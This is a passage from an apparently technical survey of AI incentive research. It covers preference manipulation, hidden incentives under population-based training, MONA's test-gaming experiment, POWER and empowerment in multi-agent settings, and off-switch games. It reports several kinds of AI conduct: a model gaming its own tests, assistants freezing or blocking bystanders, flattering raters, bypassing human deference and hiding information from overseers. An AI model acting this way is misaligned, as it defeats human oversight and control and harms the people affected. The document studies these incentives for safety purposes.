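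In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. He rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 with his original views and at 100 as a conspiracy theorist. If he always rates inaction at 0, his original preferences favour never showing them and his altered ones favour always showing them. No policy is then optimal for both, so "optimal" has no clear meaning until someone decides which preferences count.

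Adding θ to the state lets an analyst predict how Bob's preferences will develop, but it doesn't settle which of those preferences to use when evaluating the result. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics may not determine the answer, because a different story with the same numbers can suggest a different choice. If the system were encouraging Bob to take up exercise, which he hated until he was fit, many people would favor his later preferences.

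They compare eight ways of choosing. The table shows what each recommends for Bob over three steps, starting from his original views.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that step | Show | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | Show | Ignores all earlier objections |
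| Initial reward | Those he starts with | Do nothing | Locks in his starting preferences, good or bad |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Do nothing | Can't help him improve on how he would have developed anyway |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, with no effect on how they develop | Do nothing | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Misses delayed harm and limits what the system can do |
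| Privileged reward | One set that the designer selects | Depends on the set | Someone has to justify the selection |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have | Do nothing | May allow only inaction |

Under real-time reward, showing him the material at every step earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him. Under final reward it earns 300, because all three steps are evaluated by Bob's final preferences, which are those of a conspiracy theorist. Under initial reward the system doesn't convert him, but if he were a conspiracy theorist when it first learned his preferences, it would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as inaction under every reachable set of preferences. It then excludes any policy if another acceptable policy is better under some of those preferences and worse under none. In Bob's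 case, inaction is the only policy that meets both conditions.

Some existing training methods use similar objectives. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time uses something like real-time reward, because users click according to their current preferences. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to final reward, and it gives the model an incentive to win over the rater by flattery or by hiding information.

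Judging by initial preferences doesn't prevent all influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek most wants to be a poet but would dislike the life once he became one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences encourages him to write and to continue, although he then rates every step at −10. Carroll and colleagues count this as an incentive for influence because every optimal policy changes how his preferences develop, compared with inaction. But the assistant gains nothing from his dislike, so it need not have an instrumental control incentive on his preferences. Carroll and colleagues' definition covers side effects that the causal definition is designed to exclude.

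Looking further ahead can strengthen or weaken a system's incentive to influence people. Under real-time reward, converting Bob brings a net gain only if there are three or more steps to go. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for systems that can permanently change a person's preferences. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that looks far enough ahead has an incentive to make the change. Clickbait, by contrast, raises engagement now but erodes trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further may not.

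### Influence across episodes

Many training methods are meant to ignore the future, and in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ask whether they do. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system's outputs change the data it later receives. For instance, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. An incentive to cause such a shift is present if the shift would improve performance. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if the training method wouldn't lead a system to act on it even with unlimited capacity and experience.

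Their clearest test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. The table shows its reward at each step.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Each defection adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that cares only about the current step should therefore defect every time. This earns it −0.5 per step, while always cooperating would earn 0. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so cooperation is a sign that the agent is giving up current reward to get more later.

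A simple learning algorithm passed the test by defecting. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each still learned only from its current reward. Agents that had cooperated tended to score better when population-based training compared them, so it copied them.

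A similar test used prediction instead of rewards. A system had to predict two random numbers, each averaging 0, so predicting 0 for both minimized the expected current error. Predicting more than 0.5 for one number added at least 0.25 to the current squared error, but it removed the randomness from the other number at the next step and so reduced the later error. Simple training again produced systems that did not do this, while population-based training often produced systems that did.

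A longer time horizon doesn't fully explain the cooperation, since some agents cooperated even when the outer process compared them after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that agents can also learn to cooperate because cooperation correlates with a higher current reward, even though it doesn't cause it. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so its current reward tends to be higher. If the previous action matched the present one in 90% of the agent's records for each action, the average reward would be −0.1 for cooperating and −0.4 for defecting, even though switching to defection would raise the current reward every time. They found that Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, could fail in this way without any outer process. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

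An MDP that covers one episode at a time can't represent this incentive. In the game, each step is its own episode, and its starting state is the previous action. Defecting is optimal in both states, and its effect on the next starting state adds no reward within the episode. To find the incentive, an analyst has to model a longer stretch of training and include the score by which the outer process selects learners. Arrows then run from the current action to the next starting state and from there to that score. Two training methods can therefore give an agent the same reward but reveal different incentives.

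To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to near its original level in most versions of the game, though it stayed as high as 20% in some small populations. Moving the learners didn't work in their simulated news recommender. There, population-based training improved accuracy faster than simple training, but it also changed users' interests more and altered the mix of users sooner.

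### Removing one route to the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove an incentive by changing what the agent gets credit for. They call part of the environment delicate if it is easy to harm on purpose and a good reward for it is hard to specify. A person's political views are one example. The agent should still respond to them, but it shouldn't gain by changing them.

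The designer chooses the delicate variables Z and a default action ā, and fixes a policy π for the agent's later actions. The score for an action a is then

E[U] when the agent takes a and then follows π, but Z develops as it would have after ā

This removes the action's effect through Z and keeps its other effects. In the causal diagram, it cuts every path from the action to Z, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

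In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can only get past by pushing them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its actions as if the person would stay on the path even if pushed, so it sees no gain from pushing and goes the long way. If the person has already fallen in by accident, it takes the short way. Its choice still depends on where the person is, but it has no incentive to move them.

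Designers can estimate how Z would have developed by simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how Z usually changes, or freezing Z at its current or starting value. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in the same simulated recommender, treating users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service. They applied the correction to the score that population-based training used to select systems, where the incentive had appeared. All three methods reduced the drift in users' interests without noticeably harming accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Moving systems between environments reduced drift at first but eventually increased it.

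Interests still drifted under every method, even random recommendation, because users in the simulation always became more interested in whatever the system showed them. A path-specific objective is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues consider stability plausible for some systems but hard to prove, and note that several earlier proposals assumed it without saying so.

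The calculation also needs causal knowledge that may be hard to get. Experiments alone can't identify these effects when they extend over more than one step, because nobody can observe an environment in which the agent has acted but Z has the value it would have had under the default action. A simulation can supply the comparison, but it is only as reliable as its model of the delicate variable, and beliefs and preferences are hard even to measure. Designers must also decide which variables are delicate, which is partly an ethical question.

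Carroll and colleagues group the method with those that judge by natural shifts in preferences, so they expect it to share their weaknesses. An assistant that judged Derek's life by the preferences he would have had without it would still encourage him to become a poet. It would also get no credit for helping someone abandon a harmful view they would otherwise have kept.

### Approval in place of outcomes

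The training method in *MONA* cuts the paths through all later rewards instead of those through a chosen variable. The approval reward for each action is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, so the agent can still learn multi-step plans. The method aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through several steps that together do something its designers wouldn't want.

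In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward if the tests were correct, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and another if the program passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that a trivial program would pass. It scored well in training but badly on separate, better tests. With the approval method, it scored lower in training but higher on the separate tests, because it no longer received credit for writing tests that made the programming step easier.

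The overseer in the experiment didn't need to recognise the trick, as long as the approval didn't depend on how the program later performed. If approval depends on observed outcomes, multi-step hacking can return even though the agent optimises one step at a time. The results of Krueger and colleagues suggest that a related problem could arise when developers train several agents this way and keep the one with the best long-run results, because this outer selection could favour agents that influence later steps.

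The method also reduces performance, because an agent won't learn a good plan whose value its overseer can't see, such as a brilliant move in Go that looks like a blunder to experts. *MONA* therefore doesn't recommend the method for today's systems, whose mistakes it says have limited effects, but presents it as a tool for much more capable ones.

An agent can still get approval for a single action dishonestly, such as by telling the overseer what they want to hear, so the overseer must be able to judge individual steps. Approval also reflects the overseer's preferences at the time. If Derek were the overseer and didn't foresee how he would change, he would approve each step towards becoming a poet, and an agent trained on his approval would help him become one, even though he would come to dislike that life.

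## Whose power counts when several agents optimise

Power is the third point on which the repairs differ. POWER is the best value an agent can attain from a position, averaged over many possible goals. When other agents also optimise, that value depends on their policies, so POWER is undefined until the analyst specifies those policies. Enlarging the state doesn't help, because a state records where the other agents are but not how they will respond. The permutation argument has the same gap, because it starts from a list of outcomes that the agent can reach, and other agents may be able to block some of them.

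### One position, three values

Suppose a warehouse robot can go to a red shelf or a blue shelf, and a guard can stand at either. The robot is equally likely to want red parcels or blue ones. A parcel of the colour it wants is worth 10 and one of the other colour is worth 4, but the robot gets nothing if the guard is at the same shelf. The table gives the payoffs of a robot that wants red.

| | Guard at red | Guard at blue |
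|---|---|---|
| Robot goes to red | 0 | 10 |
| Robot goes to blue | 4 | 0 |

The game lasts one step, so the robot's POWER is its best expected payoff, averaged over the two goals. One option is to take the guard's current policy as given. If the guard always stands at red, the robot goes to blue under either goal and gets 4 or 10, so its POWER is 7.

Another option is to assume equilibrium play. Suppose the guard earns 1 for standing at the shelf the robot visits, but doesn't know which colour the robot wants. In equilibrium, the robot goes for the colour it wants and the guard might choose a shelf by tossing a coin. The robot then succeeds half the time, so its POWER is 5. Every equilibrium of this game gives the robot the same POWER, but in games like the hiring example, where payoffs differ between equilibria, the analyst would also have to choose an equilibrium.

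The analyst can also assume a worst-case opponent, here a guard who knows the robot's goal and tries to defeat it. If the robot wants red, the guard stands at the red shelf 5/7 of the time, and the robot earns 20/7 on average whichever shelf it chooses. It earns the same average when it wants the other colour, so its POWER is about 2.9.

Whether the robot has more POWER at the shelves or at a private locker that nobody can block depends on the assumption about the guard, even though the robot's abilities stay the same. If the locker's contents are worth 6 under either goal, the locker offers less POWER than the shelves under the guard's current policy but more in equilibrium. If the contents are worth 4, the locker offers less in equilibrium but more in the worst case.

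### POWER in games

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) includes the other agents' policies in its definition of POWER. In a comment on the post, Turner recalls that he first thought of power as the ability to enforce one's will against the best efforts of everyone else, which is the worst-case reading, but decided that this "wasn't quite right". In an MDP, POWER measures what an agent can do in its current state. The post treats the other players' strategies as the corresponding "situation" in a game played once.

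The game is Bayesian, with player i's type tᵢ determining its goal, and the players choose their actions simultaneously. If σ is the set of all their strategies and σ₋ᵢ is everyone's except player i's, then

POWER(i, σ) = E over tᵢ of [max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

where fᵢ is the reward that a player of type tᵢ can expect from action aᵢ. Player i's own strategy doesn't appear on the right, because POWER measures how well the player could do and not how well it does.

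Stavrianos and Turner prove a theorem about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. For any strategies σ,

Σᵢ POWER(i, σ) ≥ c

and the two sides are equal exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short. A player's best action earns at least as much as the player's actual strategy, and the expected rewards from the actual strategies add up to c. The sum of POWER can therefore equal c only if every player is already responding optimally.

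In ordinary matching pennies, played for a stake of 1, Alice's gain is always Bob's loss, so c is 0.

| Alice shows heads | Bob shows heads | Alice's POWER | Bob's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 75% of the time | Half the time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half the time | Half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both players always show heads, each could win every round if the other didn't change, so the sum of their POWER counts the same prize twice. When Alice improves her play from 75% heads to 50%, her own POWER stays at 0, while Bob's falls by the 0.5 he could have gained from her mistake.

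One reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, objected that total POWER is greater the worse everybody plays, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner replied that measuring shares would make a varying total look constant, and that everyday intuitions about power are wrong here. The definition is consistent, but Kokotajlo's objection limits how the total can be used. The total adds up opportunities that the players can't all take, so a large total doesn't mean they could all do well.

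The equality implies that if the players are in equilibrium before and after some change, and c stays the same, any POWER that one player gains must come from the others. Stavrianos and Turner call this power-scarcity and suggest that it becomes more severe as agents become more capable and stop leaving opportunities unexploited. They conjecture that something similar holds outside constant-sum games.

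Common-payoff games, in which all players have the same rewards, are the opposite extreme. Stavrianos and Turner suspect that each player in them has as much POWER as if it chose everyone's actions. That can't be true of every equilibrium. If two players each earn 2 when both go left, 1 when both go right and nothing otherwise, then both going right is an equilibrium. Each player's POWER there is 1, but it would be 2 if that player could choose for both. Shared goals prevent scarcity only if the players coordinate well. A follow-up post, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, treats constant-sum and common-payoff games as the limiting cases of a more general relationship between how well agents' goals agree and how scarce POWER is.

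### Two agents in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied POWER in simulations of two agents whose goals were neither opposed nor shared. One agent, H, represents a human, and the other, A, represents a powerful AI. Harris and Suo assume that the AI learns so much faster than the human that the human seems not to change while the AI learns.

They first drew many reward functions for H and found the best policy for each while A moved at random. They then froze H's policies and found A's best response to each, for reward functions of its own. H's POWER in state s is

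POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_H(s | π_H, π_A) − R_H(s)]

where V_H is the value that H's old policy π_H earns once A follows its new policy π_A. A's POWER has the same form. However, A's policy is a best response to H's, whereas H's policy is a best response to an agent that no longer exists. H's figure is therefore what a person who doesn't adapt would get, which may be less than the best the person could attain.

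The maze had 31 open cells, and a state consisted of both agents' positions. Harris and Suo calculated each agent's POWER in every state, then the correlation between the two agents' POWER across states. In an earlier experiment in the same series, two agents on a 3 × 3 grid always had the same reward function, and their POWER was identical in every state. The following table gives the correlations for the maze, where the agents' reward functions were unrelated.

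| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so the states that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". Forbidding the agents to share a cell weakened the correlation for short-sighted agents, because both lost POWER when they were adjacent and so had a common reason to keep apart. For far-sighted agents, the correlation became stronger. A had its highest POWER where it could trap H in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9.

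The correlations in the first column depend on how the experiment defined goals. Each agent's reward was an independent random draw for every pair of positions, so whenever A moved, H faced a new set of rewards. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, and the agents could share cells, each agent's POWER would have depended only on its own cell. The correlation over all pairs of cells would then have been zero.

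A small calculation shows how the conflict arises. Suppose H can move to either of two cells, and rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If A has only one possible move, H can pick the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3. If A has two possible moves and H can't tell which it will make, each of H's moves gives an equal chance of two rewards, and the better of these gambles averages only about 0.62. A's extra option lowers H's average reward because H cares where A goes and can't predict it. "Unrelated goals" in this experiment therefore means that each agent has arbitrary preferences about the other's location, rather than being indifferent to it.

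The corridor result is more convincing, because a blocked exit would matter even to an agent that cared only about its own position. Harris and Suo describe their findings as anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. They also report that, in early tests, the results changed fairly strongly when A followed a different policy during H's training. Gladstone AI, where they did the work, has released its code as the POWERplay toolkit, so others can test how far the results depend on these choices.

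### Empowerment

Empowerment measures an agent's control over its future without assigning it any goals. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, take the definition from work by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv in 2005:

Empowerment(s) = max over p(a | s) of I(A_T; S_T | s)

Here A_T is a sequence of T actions, S_T is the resulting state, and I is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces an observer's uncertainty about the result. When actions have deterministic results, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach with T actions. For the machine that could switch to Off or go to two work sites, one-step empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits in Standby, 1 bit at site A and 0 in Off. POWER ranks these states in the same order.

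The formula can also use future observations instead of states, and can condition on what the agent knows. The agent facing two unmarked doors then has no empowerment over where it ends up, because its choice of door gives no information about which place it will reach. With a report on the doors that is right 85% of the time, it has 0.39 bits of empowerment, and if it is certain where each door leads, it has 1 bit. Conditioning on the true layout instead would give the agent 1 bit even if it knew nothing about the doors.

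Empowerment also depends on how states are divided up. If a log records which dead button the machine presses in Off, the machine can choose between two results there, so its empowerment is 1 bit, the same as at site A.

Researchers have proposed empowerment as an objective for assistants, since an assistant that increases a person's control doesn't have to guess what the person wants. Yang and colleagues tested how such an assistant affects a bystander. In their grid worlds, the assistant helps a user while the bystander pursues a goal nearby. Each person gets a reward of 1 for reaching their own goal, whatever the other does, and both can stand on the same goal square. The assistant doesn't know either goal.

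Yang and colleagues trained assistants in four grids. In one, the assistant could push and pull boxes; in another, it could only push them; and in a third, it could move any box without being physically present. In the fourth, it could also freeze the bystander for four steps. They tried four objectives: an estimate of the user's empowerment, the variance of the user's final positions, the number of states the user could reach, and the entropy of the user's final state. The bystander lost empowerment in every grid under every objective. In the grid that allowed freezing, the assistant froze the bystander more often as training went on.

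In the push-and-pull grid, the user starts trapped in a corner. The assistant frees the user by pushing a box that then blocks the bystander's way out of a hallway. Moving aside without pushing the box would have helped the user just as much. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but its objective didn't reward doing so.

To see whether this depended on the goals, Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of this grid by moving the goals and the keys that people must collect first. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it stopped the assistant from pushing the box into place. This is strong evidence that the harm doesn't require conflicting goals. It is much weaker evidence of how common the harm would be elsewhere, because all 110 versions had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, and Yang and colleagues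 had designed the grid by hand to include a bottleneck.

They then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In the same 106 layouts, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest, although they had expected it to leave much of the problem unsolved. The user's reward was significantly lower than with the assistant that served the user alone, and the bystander's was higher. Summing empowerment gives a bit of the bystander's control the same weight as a bit of the user's, and a designer who wanted to favour the user would have to justify different weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each could do.

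The paper also gives a condition under which the assistant must harm the bystander. Suppose some of the assistant's actions increase the user's empowerment but each harm the bystander by at least δ. If the assistant takes these actions at least η more often in total than a reference assistant, and its other behaviour offsets at most ε of the harm, the bystander is worse off whenever ηδ > ε. The condition is better suited to accounting for harm than to predicting it, because η and ε depend on what the assistant learns to do.

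### The guess about how others respond

A reader of Stavrianos and Turner's post, adamShimi, pointed out that their definition requires finding out what the other players will do, which "creates a whole new complex problem of inferring strategies". The objection applies to every measure in this section except the worst-case measure. Even an agent's empowerment, which is defined without goals, depends on how other agents' actions affect the results of its own.

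The guess was false in the assistant experiment, where the estimate of empowerment assumed that everyone moved at random but the simulated people followed planned routes to their goals. For a given assumption about everyone else, the estimate is a lower bound on the maximum in the definition. Yang and colleagues defend random movement as a cautious assumption and call the estimate a lower bound on the user's effective empowerment, meaning the mutual information under the user's real policy, but that isn't true in general. A user who always acts in the same way has an effective empowerment of zero, because nobody learns anything from seeing the user's actions.

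A better model of people would make the guess more accurate but wouldn't remove the need to guess. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that AI systems softly maximise an aggregate measure of human power, and cautiously suggests that this may be safer than giving them a utility function directly. Its algorithms calculate the measure from a model of the world, so that model or the learning procedure has to include the assumptions about how people and machines respond to one another.

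An analyst can at least check whether the guess matters. The warehouse robot's POWER at the shelves ranges from 2.9, if the guard knows its goal and opposes it, to 10, if the guard always stands aside. A locker worth 2 is therefore a weaker position than the shelves under every assumption about the guard, and a locker worth 12 is a stronger one. If the locker is worth between 2.9 and 10, the ranking depends on the guard.

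The right value also depends on the question. The worst case is appropriate for finding out whether people could keep control of a system whatever it did, and it requires no forecast. Predicting whether the robot will go to the shelves requires the policy that the robot expects the guard to follow, including any change the guard would make after learning that the robot is coming.

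## Whether deference and interruption survive

Shutdown is the fourth point on which the repairs differ. The permutation argument implies that most goals favour staying on over a shutdown that leads to a single state. In a game between a person and a machine, the machine's goals can instead favour allowing shutdown, because a machine that shares the person's goals may learn something useful from the person's decision to stop it. The first results about such games were reassuring, but they assumed that the person knew everything relevant the machine knew. Early results about interrupting machines that learn by trial and error were also limited, because they assumed that only one machine was learning.

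### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Both get a payoff of U if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

Suppose U is equally likely to be 6 or −4. Acting at once earns 1 on average. A rational human allows the action only when U is 6, so waiting earns 3. In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

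Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. For a rational human this becomes

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0)}

which is 2 in the example. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could have either sign. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, this is the theorem that information can't hurt a single decision-maker, because the human's choice reveals the sign of U.

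This works only if the human's choice depends on U. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would earn only 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point by replacing the human with a chance node that is independent of U. A chance node that depended on U in the same way as a rational human's choice would preserve the incentive to wait, so the arrow from U to the switch matters more than whether the analyst models the human as an agent.

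If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting earns 3 − 5e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only when the human is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also analyse the case where the human makes fewer errors as the stakes rise and the robot's beliefs are normally distributed. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

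The incentive to wait can also disappear with repetition. Suppose e is 0.1 and the robot faces the same decision twice, with the same U. The first time, waiting earns 2.5 on average and acting at once earns 1. If the human allows the action, the robot becomes 90% sure that U is 6. The second time, assuming the human's errors are independent, acting at once earns 5.0 and waiting earns 4.82, so the robot stops waiting after one approval. If the human had switched it off the first time, it would still wait the second time, since waiting would earn 0.18 and acting at once would lose 3. An analyst who studied only the first round would wrongly conclude that the robot always defers.

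### When the assistant knows something the human doesn't

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the human and the AI assistant each see only part of the state. The state is drawn at random, and each receives an observation that depends on it. The assistant then acts, waits or switches itself off, and if it waits, the human decides. They still share a payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. Garber and colleagues look for optimal policy pairs, those with the highest expected payoff.

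In the main example, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether its code for the job is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff for running the code in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
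| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing from its question. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 with version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 with version 2.0, so she agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Suppose instead that the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only when the code is modern. The human then knows that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks. She refuses with version 1.0 and agrees with version 2.0, and the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies has an expected payoff this high.

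Always waiting isn't an equilibrium of this game. When the assistant sees legacy code, it expects a payoff of 1 from acting and −0.5 from waiting, because the human would agree in exactly the wrong case. The assistant therefore has an incentive to bypass the human, even though she is perfectly rational and wants the same thing it does.

Garber and colleagues also identify when deference is safe. The assistant's observation is redundant if it carries no information about the state beyond what the human's observation carries:

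Oᴬ ⊥ S | Oᴴ

Here Oᴬ and Oᴴ are the assistant's and the human's observations, S is the state, and ⊥ means "independent of". If the assistant's observation is redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant always waits, and if the human's is redundant, there is one in which the assistant never waits. In each case, the better-informed side can make the decision alone without loss. Neither side has to know the full state, so the result covers more than the original game, in which the human knows U.

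The result shows that an assistant can defer and still be optimal, but not that every optimal assistant defers. If both sides see the same thing, both conditions hold, so the assistant always waits in one optimal pair and never waits in another. A designer can rely on deference only if it occurs in every optimal pair, just as an analyst can rely on an incentive in a game only if it is present in every equilibrium.

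### More information, less deference

Garber and colleagues show that an assistant may defer less as the human learns more. Suppose there are three versions of the operating system and two types of code, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| | Code type A | Code type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, she can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. She refuses in both cases, because running the code would lose 0.75 on average, but agrees when the version is 2.0. The assistant does best by waiting with either type of code, and the expected payoff is 1.

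If the human sees the full version number, the optimal assistant waits only with type B and runs type A without asking. She then refuses when she sees 1.0 and agrees when she sees 1.1 or 2.0, and the payoff rises to 4/3. If the assistant kept waiting with both types, the payoff would be 7/6. Recognising version 1.1 greatly improves her judgement for type B but worsens it for type A, so the assistant stops consulting her about type A.

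Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less. In another example from Garber and colleagues, the assistant decides whether to try to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, which might introduce new ones. The programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant sees how many bugs there are.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
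| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

When the assistant can distinguish all three cases, it waits if there are few or some bugs and acts alone if there are many. This avoids every loss and earns 11/6. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases, because the 2 it gains for an expert with many bugs outweighs the 1 it loses for an expert with some. It then defers a third of the time instead of two thirds, and the payoff falls to 5/3.

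In both examples, better information raises the payoff. Garber and colleagues use a theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya to show that this holds generally. One pair of observations is at least as good as another in every game of this kind exactly when adding noise to the first pair can produce the second. The noise must be added to each side's observation separately, although the two sides may share a random draw that is unrelated to the state. Otherwise, the noise could carry information about one side's observation to the other. The rule does not extend to deference. New information lets the two sides act in a different set of states, and reaching the best such set may require the assistant to wait more often or less often.

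### Limited messages

If the assistant can tell the human everything it sees, always waiting is optimal again. In the first file-deletion game, this would raise the payoff from 7/4 to 2. But a limited ability to send messages can reduce deference. The payoffs below are adapted from an example by Garber and colleagues. The assistant sees the column, the human sees the row, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

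| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −2 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the assistant always waits and the human agrees only in row 4, which earns 2.5 on average. With two messages, the assistant does best to use one for A and the other for B, and to act alone when it sees C. This earns 3.25. If it always waited, it would have to use the same message for two columns and could earn at most 3.17. With three messages, it can identify every column and always wait, which earns 3.58.

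In the published version of this example, an assistant that always waits ties with the one that acts alone in column C, so the example doesn't quite prove the claim. The change to column C in the table breaks the tie. Making C more common and scaling the payoffs to match can bring the chance of deference as close to zero as one likes.

Letting the human send messages to the assistant can increase deference. Garber and colleagues describe a game in which the assistant defers to the human after more of its observations if the human can first send it one bit.

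### A less sophisticated human

A human who knows the assistant's policy can infer something about what the assistant saw from the fact that it asks. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores this and judges only by her own observation. The examples with three versions and with bugs give the same results for her, so the loss of deference doesn't depend on this implicit communication.

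For this human, more information can lower the payoff. Suppose an action is worth 1 in row 1 and −4 in row 3. In row 2, it is worth 2 in column A and −3 in column B. The assistant sees the column, and all six combinations are equally likely. If the human knows only whether she is in row 3, she agrees to the action in the other two rows. The assistant waits for her decision in column A and switches itself off in column B, and the average payoff is 1/2. If she can also recognise row 2, she refuses there, because the action loses 0.5 on average. They then miss the payoff of 2 in row 2, column A, and the average falls to 1/3. An assistant that chose what to show her would therefore have a reason to show her less.

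Garber and colleagues list several limits of their analysis. The game has one round, asking doesn't reduce the payoff, the two sides share that payoff, and the human is rational apart from sometimes ignoring what the assistant's question reveals. Their results concern optimal policies, which a trained system may not find. They also don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice, and they suggest that repeated interaction might create further incentives to avoid shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) is also part of the search for guarantees that a system will be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or turn it off.

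Garber and colleagues argue that losing deference may still be bad, even though an optimal pair by definition gives the human the highest payoff, because the payoff may not capture everything she wants. They cite the results on tasks that no reward can express. In the first file-deletion game, always waiting lowers the payoff by 3/4. If the payoffs might be wrong, a designer could reasonably accept that loss to keep the human in control.

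### Interfering with what the human sees

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant that shares a human's goals would ever restrict what she can see. In an assistance game, the human and the assistant have the same reward function, but only the human knows it at the start. An action interferes with her observations if some other action has the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but gives her a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if one could reproduce the second by adding noise to the first, without knowing the state, but not the reverse.

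In one example, a human asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. Only some of them are compatible with her other software, and only the assistant knows which. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. If one of three available versions is compatible, a human who chooses at random from the full list succeeds a third of the time, but she always succeeds if the assistant removes the incompatible versions. In every optimal policy pair in the game, the assistant interferes with what she sees, and she doesn't need to know that it is doing so.

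This seems to contradict the rule that extra information never hurts a single decision-maker. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by comparing policies instead of actions. As a single action, removing a version only hides information. But if the human knows that the assistant's policy is to remove exactly the incompatible versions, she can infer from the shortened list which versions are compatible. She couldn't infer this from the full list, although it would show her more about which versions are available.

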